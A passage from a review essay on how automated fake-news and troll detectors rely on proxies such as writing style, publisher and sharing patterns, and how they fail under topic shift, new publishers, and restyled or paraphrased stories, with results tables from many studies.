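A detector that ignores the facts should have an accuracy of about 0.5. The tested detector called 72.7% of the accurate Reuters excerpts true. If it also called 72.7% of the edited excerpts true, it would be right about 72.7% of the unedited half and 27.3% of the edited half, which averages 50%. Xiao and Mayer's *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) confirms that changing the facts but not the style left the classifications unchanged.

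This is strong evidence that the detector ignored whether articles were true, but much weaker evidence that Reuters style in particular influenced it. The difference between the accuracies of 0.727 and 0.673 was not statistically significant. The excerpts were also shorter and several years newer than the ISOT articles, and covered other subjects, any of which could explain why the detector did worse on them. Xiao and Mayer base their argument about house style on separate error rates, but the rates in their preprint are inconsistent with the accuracies. An accuracy of 0.727 on 100 true articles means the detector wrongly flagged about 27% of them, yet the preprint gives a false positive rate of 71%.

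The website detector that Baly and colleagues published in 2018 was designed to predict how factual and how politically biased a site was from its articles, Wikipedia page, social media accounts, web address and traffic. Xiao and Mayer removed these inputs one type at a time. The articles and Wikipedia page alone did about as well as all the inputs together on 11 of 12 test sets, and did better on five of the six test sets for bias. The other inputs added so little that the detector was in effect another text classifier and could rely on the same shortcuts.

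### When a false statement looks like a true one

Some falsehoods have no telltale style. "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki" is as neutral as the correct sentence, and a reader can only spot the mistake by knowing the answer. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built two datasets of such statements, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo. They turned questions and their known answers into statements, and made false versions by distorting the answers.

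They then tested whether a classifier would rely on an irrelevant cue. In one experiment, most of the false statements in the training set had a negative tone and most of the true ones had a positive tone, while the test set had the opposite pattern. They repeated the test with style, topic, and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the wording is to a language model. As a control, they trained the classifier on a random training set of the same size. The table shows the accuracy of DeBERTa, a neural text model, in percent.

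| Cue | NQ-Misinfo, control | NQ-Misinfo, cue reversed | Streaming-Misinfo, control | Streaming-Misinfo, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 11.5 |
| Style | 46.7 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 14.1 |
| Topic | 82.1 | 69.2 | 48.9 | 71.1 |
| Perplexity | 59.5 | 42.9 | 96.0 | 26.0 |

A score of 0% is worse than guessing, which would usually get some answers right. To be wrong every time, the classifier must have learned to rely on a cue that now indicates the wrong label, rather than on the facts.

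The control scores vary so much, from 46.7% to 97.8%, that some of the test sets are probably small, and a reversed topic cue helped on Streaming-Misinfo. The highest control scores are also suspicious because DeBERTa had no sources to consult. It may have picked up traces left by distorting the answers. The researchers also created the correlations deliberately, so the results show what a classifier does when a cue is available, not how often real datasets contain one.

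Wan and colleagues used a language model to change the sentiment, tone or word choice of texts so that these cues matched the label in training and contradicted it in testing. The average accuracy of BERT, a neural text model, fell from 78% to between 7% and 9% across 16 datasets. Classifiers trained on texts with added sentiment also improved on ordinary sentiment tests, by up to 26.7%, although they had not been trained to classify sentiment. Their confidence rose as their predictions got worse, so high confidence did not indicate a correct prediction.

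Their proposed remedy, SMF, also uses a language model, which rewrites every text before training and again before scoring. It paraphrases the text, summarises it, or neutralises a feature such as its sentiment. The largest relative gain was 838%, for a classifier that rose from only 6.8% to 63.9%. For BERT, the best version of the remedy raised accuracy to 40% against the sentiment cue, 59% against tone and 63% against word choice, all well below the original 78%. In two experiments where the added cues had hardly any effect, rewriting lowered BERT's accuracy by another two to four points.

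Rewriting therefore seems worth trying when developers have reason to suspect that a classifier relies heavily on style. It can't do much for the sentence about Thessaloniki, though. That sentence is already neutral, and a paraphrase would still name the wrong city, so the classifier would still need a source for the right one.

Wan and colleagues also prompted two language models directly, without training them on the labelled texts. The added cues made little difference, presumably because the models had never learned to associate the cues with the labels. But even before the cues were added, Mistral v3 and Llama 3 got only 54% and 59% right. Both models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about the knowledge of current ones.

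### Accounts and sharing patterns

Detectors that ignore the text and look at who shares it avoid the problem of house style, but they still measure a proxy for truth. They can misjudge a hoax shared by an honest person or an accurate train timetable posted by a deceptive account.

The proxy is particularly unreliable for detecting "trolls". Xiao and Mayer found that the papers they reviewed tended to define a troll as an account that behaves like a troll or interacts with known trolls. This definition is circular, so the results depend on the first list of known accounts, which investigators compiled largely by hand. A classifier trained on such a list can find more accounts of the same kind, with reported accuracy above 80%, but it cannot recognise a new tactic.

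Such a score may be based on very little information, as with TrollMagnifier, the account detector that Xiao and Mayer replicated. Saeed and colleagues published it in 2022 to find Reddit accounts that resembled known Russian trolls. It uses six counts, such as how often an account replies to a troll or posts under the same title as one. Xiao and Mayer reproduced the published results, but found that only one count consistently gave an accuracy above 0.6 when used alone. This was the number of comments an account had left on posts where trolls had also commented.

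Anyone who spends a lot of time in popular discussions could collect a high count without knowing that a troll was there. The data also had no timestamps, so the detector couldn't test whether accounts were coordinating. Even clear coordination would not show that accounts were fake or malicious, because volunteers may openly arrange to post the same accurate message. Someone running real troll accounts can avoid the known ones and vary what each account posts.

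Detectors based on how a story spreads can't catch it early, as Xiao and Mayer note, because they need a sharing history to analyze. The shape of a story's cascade, the tree of shares that grows from one original post, may also be a weaker sign of falsehood than it seemed when earlier work found that false news spreads faster and more broadly than true news on Twitter. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news* explains that false stories have bigger cascades, and that bigger cascades are usually broader and deeper whatever they contain. A fair comparison therefore has to match true and false stories that reached the same number of people.

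*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) compared cascades of true and false news that had reached the same size. According to Stanford News (2021), when a true and a false story had each reached 100 people, it was impossible to tell them apart from their cascades. Cascades of videos, images, news and petitions still differed in shape after matching, so the method can detect such differences. True and false news seem to spread in much the same way, except that false news is more infectious: each person who sees it is more likely to pass it on.

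A detector that relies on the shape of a story's sharing cascade may be measuring the story's popularity. Popularity is somewhat informative, because false stories spread more readily on average, but news of a real bridge collapse would also spread quickly. Other signals, such as which accounts took part, may still help detectors identify false stories, and may explain some of the high scores researchers have reported.

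The result is also easy to misread. *Tracking evolving communities in fake news cascades using temporal graphs*, which presents the newer detector TIDE-MARK, cites Juul and Ugander as showing that cascades of similar size can have very different structures. They did find this for petitions and videos, but the comparison that matters for misinformation detection is between true and false news, where they found that cascades of similar size have similar structures.

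### Can a proxy still choose what people check?

Defenders of these detectors can reply that a classifier only has to put the more doubtful items near the top of a list, and people can then check them and decide what is true. Xiao and Mayer themselves recommend more research on this kind of triage, which also fits Yee's description of such models as recommender systems.

Even a weak ranking can save reviewers work. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 posts are misinformation and reviewers have time to check 200. If they choose at random, they will find about 10 of the 500. Assume instead that they check the 200 posts a detector scores as most likely to be false, and that the scores of true and false posts follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.57, like DistilBERT's on LIAR, they would find about 17. With an AUC of 0.987, like the word-count model's on new subjects in ISOT, nearly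 all 200 would be misinformation.

A classifier can also rank articles well even when its threshold separates them badly. DistilBERT's F1 on new subjects was only 0.259, but its AUC was 0.965. Reviewers who started with its highest scores would have found many fakes, while a system that automatically applied the threshold would have demoted most of the Reuters articles.

However, the proxy is useful only while it correlates with truth in the expected direction. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, accuracy fell far below chance, which meant that true items now tended to score as false. Reviewers working down a list ranked by those scores would do worse than if they had picked posts at random. A good score on an old dataset can't rule this out, so a platform needs to test the ranking on its own recent posts.

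Reviewers must also check the facts before the score has consequences. If a platform demotes a post while it waits in the queue, as Meta may do, it has already treated the proxy as a judgment of truth. The same is true if reviewers are so rushed that they mostly approve the detector's output.

Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, found that people use factually true articles from reliable outlets to promote misleading narratives, and they argue that this may be far more common than misinformation from unreliable sites. A detector that relies on signs of who published an article would give those articles low scores, so reviewers who work from its ranking would rarely see them. If the reviewers' verdicts are then used to train the next detector, it will have the same gap. Platforms can guard against this by adding some randomly chosen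 posts to the review queue. Reviewers will find nothing wrong with most of them, but only these random checks can measure what the ranking misses.

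## Errors on new topics, events and sources

A detector stays in use long after its training data ends, so it has to score posts about people, places and websites that the data never covered. Verma's test on new subjects in ISOT was fairly mild, since all the real articles still came from Reuters.

### Three kinds of change

The simplest change a classifier faces is new subject matter, which changes the wording of the items it has to label. In early 2020, for example, articles began to use the word "COVID-19", which was not in the training data of any classifier trained in 2019. The signs of falsehood that a classifier has already learned may still work, but it has to find them in unfamiliar text.

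The share of false items, P(y), can change too. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) sorted tweets by date and found that rumours made up 55% of the earliest tweets, which they used for training, but 35% of the latest, which they used for testing. A detector trained on the earliest tweets will overestimate how likely the latest ones are to be rumours. If rumours still read the same, a developer can correct this by multiplying the detector's odds that a tweet is a rumour by the new ratio of rumours to other tweets (0.54) and dividing by the old one (1.22). A calibrated score of 0.83 then becomes 0.68, which is below a threshold of 0.8.

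No such correction works when the relation between wording and truth, P(y|x), changes. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a false post from October 2025 about a terrifying power cut that had left Barcelona dark for hours. Almost the same words would have been true in April, when a large power cut did hit the city. The paper's detector found conflicting evidence, so it relied on the post's emotional tone and correctly classified it as fake. It might well have classified a frightened resident's true post about the April power cut as fake too. Changing standards like those Yee describes can also alter this relation.

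Breaking news can combine all three kinds of change. Suppose a bridge in Porto collapses. The bridge's name was not in the detector's training data, the share of false posts may jump as rumours spread, and the claim "our bridge fell this morning", which had previously appeared only in hoaxes, is now true.

Labels for retraining arrive late because labelers first need evidence. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 4,392 claims about 737 world news events from November 2025. People then judged which claims the available evidence could settle. With evidence from at least three days before the headline, they could not settle 3,698 of the claims. On the day of the headline, 1,598 claims remained unsettled, and three days later 1,489 did.

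That looks quick, since the researchers had meant about 1,470 of the claims to stay ambiguous. But these were prominent international stories, and a reliable report on a bridge collapse in a small town may take much longer to appear. After that report appears, a fact-checker still has to choose the claim and publish a verdict, and a developer has to collect enough verdicts to train a system on.

Some language models give a firm answer before there is any basis for one. Using evidence from before the event, GPT-5.2 gave the right answer, usually "ambiguous", for 81% of the claims, while Llama 3.3 70B did so for only 24%. Answering "ambiguous" every time would have scored 84%, higher than any of the 18 models in the main test.

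### The misinfo-general benchmark

*Yesterday's News*, published in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, introduced misinfo-general, the broadest test of these shifts. The researchers started with 7.2 million news articles from 2017 to 2022. They removed duplicates, scraping errors and sites that mostly republish other people's work, which left 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They also masked publishers' references to themselves.

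The labels are distant, meaning each article inherits its publisher's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website. Questionable sources, conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, and satire count as unreliable, and everything else counts as reliable. When the researchers read 157 articles, they judged only 30 to be probably or almost certainly non-credible, and 26 of those 30 came from questionable or conspiracy publishers. The scores below therefore measure how well a model recognises unreliable publishers. The researchers assume that a shift that hurts this task would also hurt detecting false articles, which is plausible but untested.

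They trained DeBERTa-v3, a neural text model, and held out a different kind of material in each test. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| Material held out of training | MCC on familiar material | MCC on held-out material |
|---|---|---|
| Random articles | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
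| All articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The model performed no worse on articles about the pandemic. Established publishers apparently wrote about it much as they had written about other subjects, so the model could still recognise them. The test was also easier than real use, because the training data included articles on other subjects from 2020 to 2022.

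Models had much more trouble with most new kinds of publisher than with new events. *Yesterday's News* suggests that questionable sources deliberately imitate reliable ones, while conspiracy sites tend to write about separate topics. A model trained on conspiracy sites can therefore do well by spotting strange topics, but this doesn't help it detect questionable sources. Holding out only the least frequent publishers reduced performance less, presumably because similar publishers remained in the training data.

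The model's performance fell most when right-leaning publishers were held out of training and used for testing. Judging by the reported F1 scores, the share of articles it misclassified rose from about 9% to about half. Politics may not fully explain the drop. Right-leaning publishers supply a large part of the unreliable articles, and the F1 scores imply that at most about 15% of the articles from the remaining publishers were unreliable. The model therefore had few unreliable articles to learn from, and the held-out articles probably included a much higher share of them.

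Political differences remained even when the model had trained on every group. The researchers estimated how often it classified a typical publisher's articles correctly:

| Publisher's rating | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Questionable source | 46% | 46% | 31% |
| Conspiracy or pseudoscience | 32% | 79% | 31% |

The model wrongly flagged about 21% of articles from reliable right-leaning publishers, compared with 7% of those from reliable centrist ones. It also missed more of the questionable articles from right-leaning publishers. The ratings come from a single site with an American outlook, so some of these "errors" may be disagreements with that site's judgement.

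Accuracy was also lower for publishers with fewer articles in the training data. Each tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles multiplied the odds of a correct classification by about 1.9. A local newspaper with 50 training articles is therefore more likely to have its work misclassified than a national one with 5,000, even if both are equally careful.

### Later rumours and unseen events

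Most researchers test rumour detectors with a random split, which puts posts from the same week in both training and test data. A chronological split trains on older posts and tests on newer ones, as a detector in use must. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras compared the two splits on four collections of posts. They sorted rumours and other posts by date separately, so the share of rumours stayed the same in training and test data. The table gives BERT's F1 scores in percent.

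| Collection | Posts | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 742 | 87.9 | 52.8 |
| Twitter 16 | 410 | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 5,802 | 84.8 | 75.7 |
| Weibo | 4,664 | 91.2 | 87.5 |

On the two small collections, the detector seemed excellent when the data was split at random but did little better than guessing when it was split chronologically. Near-copies explain some of the difference. In a random split of Twitter 15, 35 of the 149 test tweets were almost identical to a training tweet, and BERT classified all 35 correctly. But it also classified 102 of the other 114 correctly, or 89%, compared with 57% of all test tweets in the chronological split. Most of the advantage must therefore have come from a looser similarity between training and test tweets, probably shared topics. Rumours on one topic tend to appear within a short time, and a random split scatters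 them across training and test data.

PHEME is a collection of posts about nine breaking news events, such as a shooting in Ottawa, so the researchers could also train on eight events and test on the ninth. BERT's F1 in this test was 70.7. PHEME separates rumours from other posts, and a rumour can be true, so even a perfect score would not mean that a system can detect falsehoods.

In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) found that detectors still depended too much on the original post even when they also used comments and user profiles, which might seem less tied to a topic. On a version of Twitter 15 with four labels, the accuracy of a model that analyses the network of comments fell from 84% to 42% on later rumours.

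On the Weibo collection, however, a model that also uses the comments fell only from 95.5% to 94.6%. The posts labelled as non-rumours there came from mainstream news media, so the model may have been recognising the type of source, a cue that changes little over time.

These are old models, and the collections date from 2020 or earlier. Wei and colleagues collected 3,487 newer articles, from June 2024 to September 2025. Seven detectors that don't search for evidence had accuracies between 0.76 and 0.96 on three older collections, but only 0.49 to 0.57 on the new one, where always answering "real" would have scored 0.56.

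Time is only part of the reason, because the new fakes were also a different kind of falsehood. The researchers made them by having a language model alter real articles, for example by changing names, dates or places. Their own system scored 0.756 with the help of web searches, but reliable evidence is often missing when news breaks.

### Topics on which language models do worse

Large language models are trained on a much wider range of text than these classifiers are, but their performance still varies by topic. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, generated 6,798 fake news articles on eight topics and compared how well GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash detected them. Both models did better on AI and technology and significantly worse on COVID-19 and public health. GPT-5.1 was also comparatively weak on local and community news, and Gemini 3 Flash on politics and policy.

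The researchers suggest that the models' training data contains more about technology than about local affairs or specialised medicine. This seems reasonable, but they didn't test it. Every article in the benchmark was fake, so the accuracy they report is really recall. A model that flagged technology stories more readily would score better on that topic, even if it also flagged more of the true ones. The study therefore doesn't show how often either model would flag a local newspaper's real reporting. Newer models have replaced both and may be weak on different topics.

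Information about publishers learned in training can also make a language model look better at handling new material than it is. On a sample of 28,000 articles from misinfo-general, DeepSeek's reasoning model had an MCC of 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the specially trained models. But its written reasoning often referred to publishers and people whose reliability it had learned about in training, and it would have no such information about a new website.

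### What the remedies gain

One remedy tries to hide the event from the detector. EANN, a detector from 2018, has three parts. One turns a post into a list of features, another uses the features to predict whether the post is fake, and a third uses them to guess which event it concerns. The developer trains the third part to guess well, and trains the first to minimise

L(fake) − λL(event),

where each L is the error of one prediction and λ sets the balance between them. The features should then help to identify fakes while giving away as little as possible about the event. The same method can hide the publisher or subject area, which researchers call the domain.

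Training detectors to ignore which event a story covers has not solved the problem. EANN, which is trained this way, scored 0.499 on Wei and colleagues' recent news, no better than detectors without such training. Hiding the event can't supply missing facts, and it may remove useful information if some events attract more hoaxes than others.

Other methods adapt the detector to a particular new source. *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests one such method on real news photographs with the wrong captions. The researchers trained the detector on labelled examples from USA Today and the Washington Post and tested it on the BBC or the Guardian, then did the reverse. During training, the detector also saw unlabelled examples from the target organisation and learned to give them features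 similar to those of the labelled examples. This alignment added between 0.8 and 3.4 points of F1.

At test time, the system adapted again:

1. It predicted labels for the unlabelled examples from the target.
2. It kept the predictions with high confidence and stable features.
3. It treated those predictions as correct and updated part of the model.

This added another 1.0 to 3.2 points. Without the second step, the results for three of the four organisations were worse than with no test-time training. Confidence can be a poor filter, though. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, classifiers grew more confident as their predictions got worse, and a system like this would then train on its own mistakes.

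The complete system beat the best earlier method by only 0.3 to 0.9 points. All four targets were large, established news organisations, and the system needed a supply of their material before it could adapt to them. These gains don't apply to the first article from an unknown website.

A third approach adds features that should depend less on the source. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* combines word features with an article's genre, its topic and counts of 23 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language. On new sources, the model with words alone had an F1 of 0 and the combined model had 88.4, but this gain is no evidence that the combined model could tell propaganda from reliable news. The word model's accuracy was 20.5%, evidently because it labelled every article reliable, so about 79.5% of the test articles were propaganda. A program that labelled every article propaganda would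 therefore have an accuracy of 79.5% and an F1 of about 88.5, which are almost exactly the combined model's scores.

*An Investigation into the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (Hoy, 2024) offers somewhat better support for this approach. Models based on words did poorly when tested on other datasets, while features such as punctuation and sentence structure did better, as did adverts, share buttons and affiliate links. These features are still only proxies for accuracy, and a publisher can remove its adverts without correcting its stories.

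Regular retraining is the most obvious remedy. In misinfo-general's tests on articles from 2022, a model trained on 2018 articles had an MCC of 0.37, compared with 0.45 for one trained on 2020 articles and 0.46 for one trained on 2022 articles. The last two years of news therefore added almost nothing. The 2018 model may have done worse partly because it had less than half as much training data. Scores were generally higher when the training and test years had more publishers in common, so retraining may help mainly by adding new publishers.

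In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training with labelled examples from the target organisation added 1.0 to 2.9 points over training on the other three organisations alone. This gain isn't available for a new source until some of its content has been labelled and used for training. Retraining probably matters more for rumours, which become outdated much faster than publishers' styles, but a rumour may have stopped spreading before anyone has labelled it.

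*A Dynamic Knowledge Update-Driven Model with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to avoid this delay. Its system extracts facts from stories it has judged true and stores them to check later ones. This could help when the correct label changes as an event develops, but if the system accepts a false story as true, it could then use that story as evidence for other false ones.

Training on more publishers gives the clearest improvement on unseen sources. In experiments on misinfo-general, keeping only the most prolific publisher in each class increased the loss of MCC on unseen publishers from about 0.1 to 0.5, although the training sets still held hundreds of thousands of articles. Allowing two or three publishers per class narrowed the gap. ISOT is close to the worst case because all its real news comes from Reuters. But even the full misinfo-general training set gave an MCC of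 only 0.37 on unseen publishers, and the MCC was lower still when the training data contained no left-leaning publishers, no right-leaning ones or no questionable sources.

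## Errors when false stories are reworded

A detector can fail by accident when it meets new topics or publishers, but people can also deliberately reword a story without changing its claim. A detector that has learned to judge stories by their style may then pass false stories and flag true ones. It may pass the bridge hoax if the story is reworded to resemble news agency copy, such as "A road bridge collapsed on Tuesday morning, officials said". The same detector may flag a report of a real collapse because its headline is "Horror as bridge plunges into river".

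Researchers usually test for these errors by having a language model rewrite the articles in a test set, and they keep each article's original label. This assumes that rewriting doesn't change the facts, but sometimes it does.

### Restyled articles

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), Wu, Guo and Hooi tested 13 detectors on three datasets: PolitiFact (political news), GossipCop (celebrity news) and LUN (reliable news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda). They used a language model to rewrite the true test articles in the style of a tabloid and the false ones in the style of a mainstream news organisation.

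The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for true articles and the F1 for false ones. Half the articles in each test set are true, so random guessing would score about 50%, and giving every article the same label would score 33%.

| Detector | PolitiFact, before → after | GossipCop, before → after | LUN, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
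| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

BERT and RoBERTa, a similar neural model, were trained on articles from each dataset, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 classified the articles using only a prompt. All 13 detectors did worse on all three datasets. The largest drop was 38.3 points, though these models are now old.

Much of the drop in detection performance comes from rewording the true stories, although the paper's title refers to disguised false ones. Wu and colleagues made four versions of each test set by combining two mainstream styles for the false stories with two tabloid styles for the true ones. For RoBERTa on LUN, F1 changed by about 16 points when they switched the tabloid style, compared with about one point when they switched the mainstream style.

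The researchers also built SheepDog, a detector trained on several restylings of each article, which later studies have used for comparison.

### Paraphrase and tone

A paraphrase changes the wording without aiming at a particular style. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) tested 17 detectors on text paraphrased by three models. On items about COVID-19, every detector did worse with every paraphraser. BERT's F1 fell from 93.0% to 92.2% on GPT's paraphrases, 90.2% on Llama's and 87.7% on those from Pegasus, an older model. Pegasus lowered the 17 scores by 3 to 7 points, but it also preserved meaning least well, so altered claims may explain some of the drop.

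On LIAR, with all six grades, paraphrasing had no consistent effect. BERT's accuracy rose from 23.2% to between 23.8% and 25.1%, while that of an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, fell from 25.8% to 22.9% on GPT's paraphrases. The detectors were already so inaccurate on LIAR that paraphrasing could not lower their accuracy much.

Das and Dodge suspect that changes in sentiment explain some of the failures. In one example, BERT flagged a false message with mostly negative wording but accepted a mildly positive paraphrase of it. About 7% of GPT's COVID-19 paraphrases had a large shift in sentiment, but the study doesn't show that detectors failed more often on those.

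Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, tested detectors on true stories reworded to be more negative and false stories reworded to be more positive. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 81.3% to 59.8% on PolitiFact and from 74.1% to 58.0% on GossipCop. SheepDog's fell from 89.9% to 78.4% on PolitiFact and from 77.1% to 70.6% on GossipCop. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which had no special training, lost only 4 to 5.5 points, but their scores started much lower, between 47% and 73%.

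The researchers then rewrote every story in each of three tones and counted how often Llama changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. Before the rewriting, Llama had correctly classified 267 false stories and 633 true ones on GossipCop.

| New tone | False stories that now passed | True stories now flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 128 (48%) | 81 (13%) |
| Positive | 26 (10%) | 260 (41%) |
| Negative | 34 (13%) | 299 (47%) |

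Llama treated a neutral tone as a sign of truth and any strong emotion, even a cheerful one, as a sign of falsehood. An average score can hide this pattern. F1 was almost the same on the negative versions (54.3%) as on the original stories (54.4%), because the negative tone also led Llama to catch 272 false stories it had missed before.

Some of the newly flagged stories may no longer have been accurate. An expert who compared 30 PolitiFact rewrites with their originals found changed facts, mostly in quotations, in three of the ten negative versions and none in the ten neutral ones.

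### Wrong and still confident

A detector that became less confident as it became less accurate would at least give reviewers a warning. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested this with three language models on Wu and colleagues' ordinary and restyled articles. They measured the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

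where the n predictions fall into ten bands b according to their confidence, and n_b is the number in a band. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, worst restyled set | ECE, ordinary | ECE, mean of four restyled sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, PolitiFact | 74.4% | 33.3% | 0.12 | 0.39 |
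| LLaMA-3-8B, LUN | 86.9% | 37.1% | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, GossipCop | 59.6% | 32.8% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PolitiFact | 76.7% | 32.2% | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LUN | 88.7% | 40.7% | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GossipCop | 62.3% | 31.4% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B, PolitiFact | 74.4% | 36.7% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B, LUN | 77.3% | 40.3% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B, GossipCop | 58.5% | 35.7% | 0.18 | 0.40 |

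Accuracy on the worst restyled set fell significantly below 50% in all nine cases, which is worse than a coin flip. Accuracy that low requires errors on both true and false articles. LLaMA's accuracies on the true and false LUN articles must average 37.1%, so even if it misclassified every article in one group, it also misclassified at least a quarter of the other.

LLaMA's accuracy, like RoBERTa's, depended heavily on how the true stories were reworded. It was about 37% on two of the LUN sets and 59% on the other two. The two pairs differ only in which tabloid the true articles imitate, so LLaMA's accuracy on true articles must have differed by about 44 points between them.

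Singh and colleagues also read each model's provisional answer after every layer of the network. The models became overconfident partway through, and the final layers corrected this on ordinary articles but not on restyled ones.

In a separate comparison, sensational and emotional rewrites did nearly all the damage. They raised the ECE by 0.22 to 0.40, while sober rewrites changed it by between −0.03 and +0.10. This seems to conflict with the results of Tahmasebi and colleagues, whose Llama model had its lowest F1 on neutral versions. The results may differ because a rewrite does the most harm when it pushes a model further towards the answer it already favours. The Llama model already favoured "real", as it missed 525 of 792 false GossipCop stories even before they were rewritten. Singh and colleagues didn't report errors on true and false articles separately, so their results can't show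 whether this explanation is correct.

One language model, GPT-3.5, wrote all of the researchers' restyled articles, and its sensational prose may be unusually uniform. The researchers also couldn't rule out that such odd text would make the tested models worse at any task, not only at judging truth.

Newer models are vulnerable too. *MANTIS* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on PolitiFact articles, again rewritten to make false stories look more respectable and true ones less so. The model's F1 fell from 80.4% to 60.9% when the rewriting changed the writing style, to 58.4% when it changed the emotion, and to 56.8% when it changed whether a story read as public information or as a bid for attention. But the model had to answer in one word and had no search tool, so we can learn little from this test about systems that look for evidence.

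### Mostly true stories

A writer can also hide a falsehood among accurate statements, for example by reporting a real bridge collapse correctly except for its cause. Wang and colleagues compared such stories with wholly invented ones. The table shows the percentage of false stories that three models detected after a language model had revised the stories over one or more rounds. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash used a medium level of reasoning.

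| Kind of story | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented from a topic alone | 10 | 67 | 92 |
| Built around a false claim | 29 | 88 | 95 |
| True facts, slightly altered | 2 | 52 | 66 |
| True claim, mismatched context | 2 | 47 | 66 |
| Claim with an invented context | 2 | 56 | 78 |

Newer models were much better at everything, but they still missed many more mixed stories than invented ones. A detector that checks only a story's central claim has no basis for flagging the story if that claim is true. Gemini mostly cited factual inconsistencies and wrong names in its correct verdicts, while context came up more often in its mistakes.

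More reasoning helped Gemini catch every kind of story in the table. It did not do the same for GPT-5.1, whose detection rate for stories invented from a topic fell from 73% without reasoning to 67% with it. Stories were easier to catch when they had added references to invented authorities than when they had added true statements, probably because a model can recognise a fake source as wrong.

These figures measure only recall, since every story in the benchmark is fake. The labels also depend on how each story was made. Some of the mixed stories contain only a slight distortion, and a fact-checker might rate those Partly False or Missing Context.

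### When AI-written text counts as false

Some detectors learn to treat a language model's writing style as evidence that a story is false. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten versions of five neural text models on human-written true news, human-written fakes and ChatGPT-written fakes. The training data had no machine-written true news, so every machine-written article had the label "fake".

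The detectors caught at least 97.9% of the machine-written fakes, but only 30% to 78% of the human-written ones. When ChatGPT paraphrased true articles, the detectors accepted only 24% to 60% of them as true. The detectors therefore caught machine-written fakes largely by recognising ChatGPT's writing.

This also helps explain why Das and Dodge found that paraphrased fakes were harder to detect. Whether machine wording makes a false story harder or easier to detect probably depends on the detector's training data.

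Su and colleagues then added machine-paraphrased true news to the training data. The detectors labeled 88% to 97% of such articles as true, and 19 of the 20 results for human-written fakes also improved. The comparison leaves out human-written true news and machine-written fakes, so accuracy on those could have fallen unnoticed.

Honest writers now use AI often enough for this bias to matter. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found signs of AI use in 4.56% of opinion pieces that three reputable newspapers published between June and September 2025. The study also gives some reason to be suspicious of AI text. Its researchers read 100 articles that an AI-text detector had classed as AI-generated and 100 classed as human-written, and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. But a misinformation detector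 that penalised machine style would also penalise the 59% of apparently AI-generated articles in which they found no hallucinated claim.

*Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested programs that detect AI writing but don't judge whether it is true. After GPT-4o had made minimal improvements to human-written text, the programs classed between 10% and 75% of it as AI-generated, depending on the program. If a platform treated this result as a sign of misinformation, an accurate post could lose readers because its author had asked a chatbot to tidy the grammar.

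### Training a detector to ignore style

SheepDog learns from each article together with a sober version and a sensational version. Its training minimises

L(news) + L(style) + L(reasons).

The first term penalises wrong verdicts on the original article. The second penalises any difference between the verdict on the original and the verdicts on the two other versions. For the third, a language model lists what is wrong with each false article, such as a lack of credible sources, and the detector learns to predict the list. The aim is to make the detector judge the content apart from the style.

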